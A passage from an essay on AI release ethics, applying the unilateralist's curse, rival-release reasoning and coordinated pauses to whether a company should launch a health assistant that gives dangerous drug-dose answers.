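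If each developer has a chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful release to be beneficial, the chance that at least one of *N* developers makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When the harm is as large as the typical error (one standard deviation) in the developers' estimates, *p* is about 16%. The chance that someone releases the model is then about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten. The prediction that "someone will release it" can therefore be correct even when most developers rightly think that nobody should.

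Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of such a group share their evidence, discount their own optimism, or leave the decision to a vote or an institution. A developer can discount its optimism without talking to anyone by asking what it should believe if every other developer has looked at a similar model and decided to wait. In one version of their mathematical model, a member of a group of four should act only if its estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error.

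The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of ten reviewers can veto a launch, the most pessimistic reviewer decides, and the company will hold back some products that would have done more good than harm. This is an argument against giving every ethics reviewer a veto, but not against giving one to a review board that decides by majority.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the reasoning but thinks that existing institutions often solve the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He mentions large technology companies, which can release a product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to reverse the release.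 By this reasoning, a small company that sells a health assistant to three clinics needs to worry less than one whose assistant gets 5 million questions a week.

A more hostile reply, the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that people who acted against the majority, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, have often done great good, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle, but answer that other pressures may have discouraged people from acting alone, which would have made some extra boldness useful.

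But these historical figures are poor precedents for a product launch. They took large personal risks to help others, while a company that releases a flawed assistant earns money and leaves most of the risk to its users. A commenter on the post also points out that the theory assumes everyone acts for the common good. Developers have a commercial interest in releasing, so they probably err towards optimism. If so, the problem is worse than in the mathematical model, where errors in both directions are equally likely.

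#### When the argument makes itself true

Two companies can each release a flawed model because each expects the other to. Both can say afterwards that they had no choice, although neither would have released its model if it had expected the other to wait.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar problem in 1939, when he realised that uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which helped to start Britain's project. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Fear of a rival can seem reasonable at the time even when it is based on a wrong estimate of what the rival is doing.

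A company that cites a rival to justify a release can test whether it believes its own argument by asking whether it would wait if the rival agreed to wait. If it would, it should propose this before it releases. If not, the rival isn't the reason for the release. The company should also confirm that the rival has actually released its model and not rely on a rumour, as OpenAI promises to do before it relaxes its safeguards under its clause on rivals.

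Scientists have paused their work together before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing. However, the microbiologists were a small professional community, while AI developers compete for customers and investors.

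A voluntary agreement, with a public promise and an outside inspector, may be enough if each company would prefer to wait provided the other does too. Promises will probably fail if each would rather release while the other waits, and then only a law that applies to both can remove the advantage of going first. A regulator could, for example, require every health assistant to pass the same dosage test before release. Liability for injuries has a similar effect if the rival would also have to pay. Neither measure would do much about a developer in another country that publishes its model's weights.

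The length of the delay matters too. Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise to pause is strongest if a pause would last for years. An eight-week delay to fix a model's errors about drug doses is unlikely to make a company lose its place in the industry.

### What should a developer ask before deciding?

People who hold these positions would often reach different decisions about the health assistant, but they have reasons to ask many of the same questions:

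- **How wrong could the estimate of harm be?** A tenfold error would upset the calculation, break a fixed limit and make any consent misinformed.
- **Can the company get the same knowledge without putting the public at risk?** If it can, releasing in order to learn is hard to justify.
- **Who faces the worst of the harm, and who speaks for them?** The company could ask a patients' group to examine the plan and publish its reply.
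- **What would people use instead?** The company needs evidence about the alternatives, including any rival product.
- **Which result would make the company stop, and who can give the order?** Van de Poel requires that somebody is able and willing to end the experiment. The company should write down the number before launch.
- **Can the company remove most of the harm without delaying everything?**

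The answer to the last question can change the decision. Suppose that questions about drug doses make up 3% of the total but account for 90% of the dangerous answers. The company could release the assistant but block those questions for eight weeks and refer users who ask them to a pharmacist. This would give it a third option besides releasing the assistant with the flaw or withholding it for the eight weeks. The assistant would then give 38.8 million answers, of which 800 would be dangerous, or one in 48,500. Someone with a strict limit on dangerous answers might still refuse to release it, and the company would have to check that the block works when a parent misspells the name of the drug.
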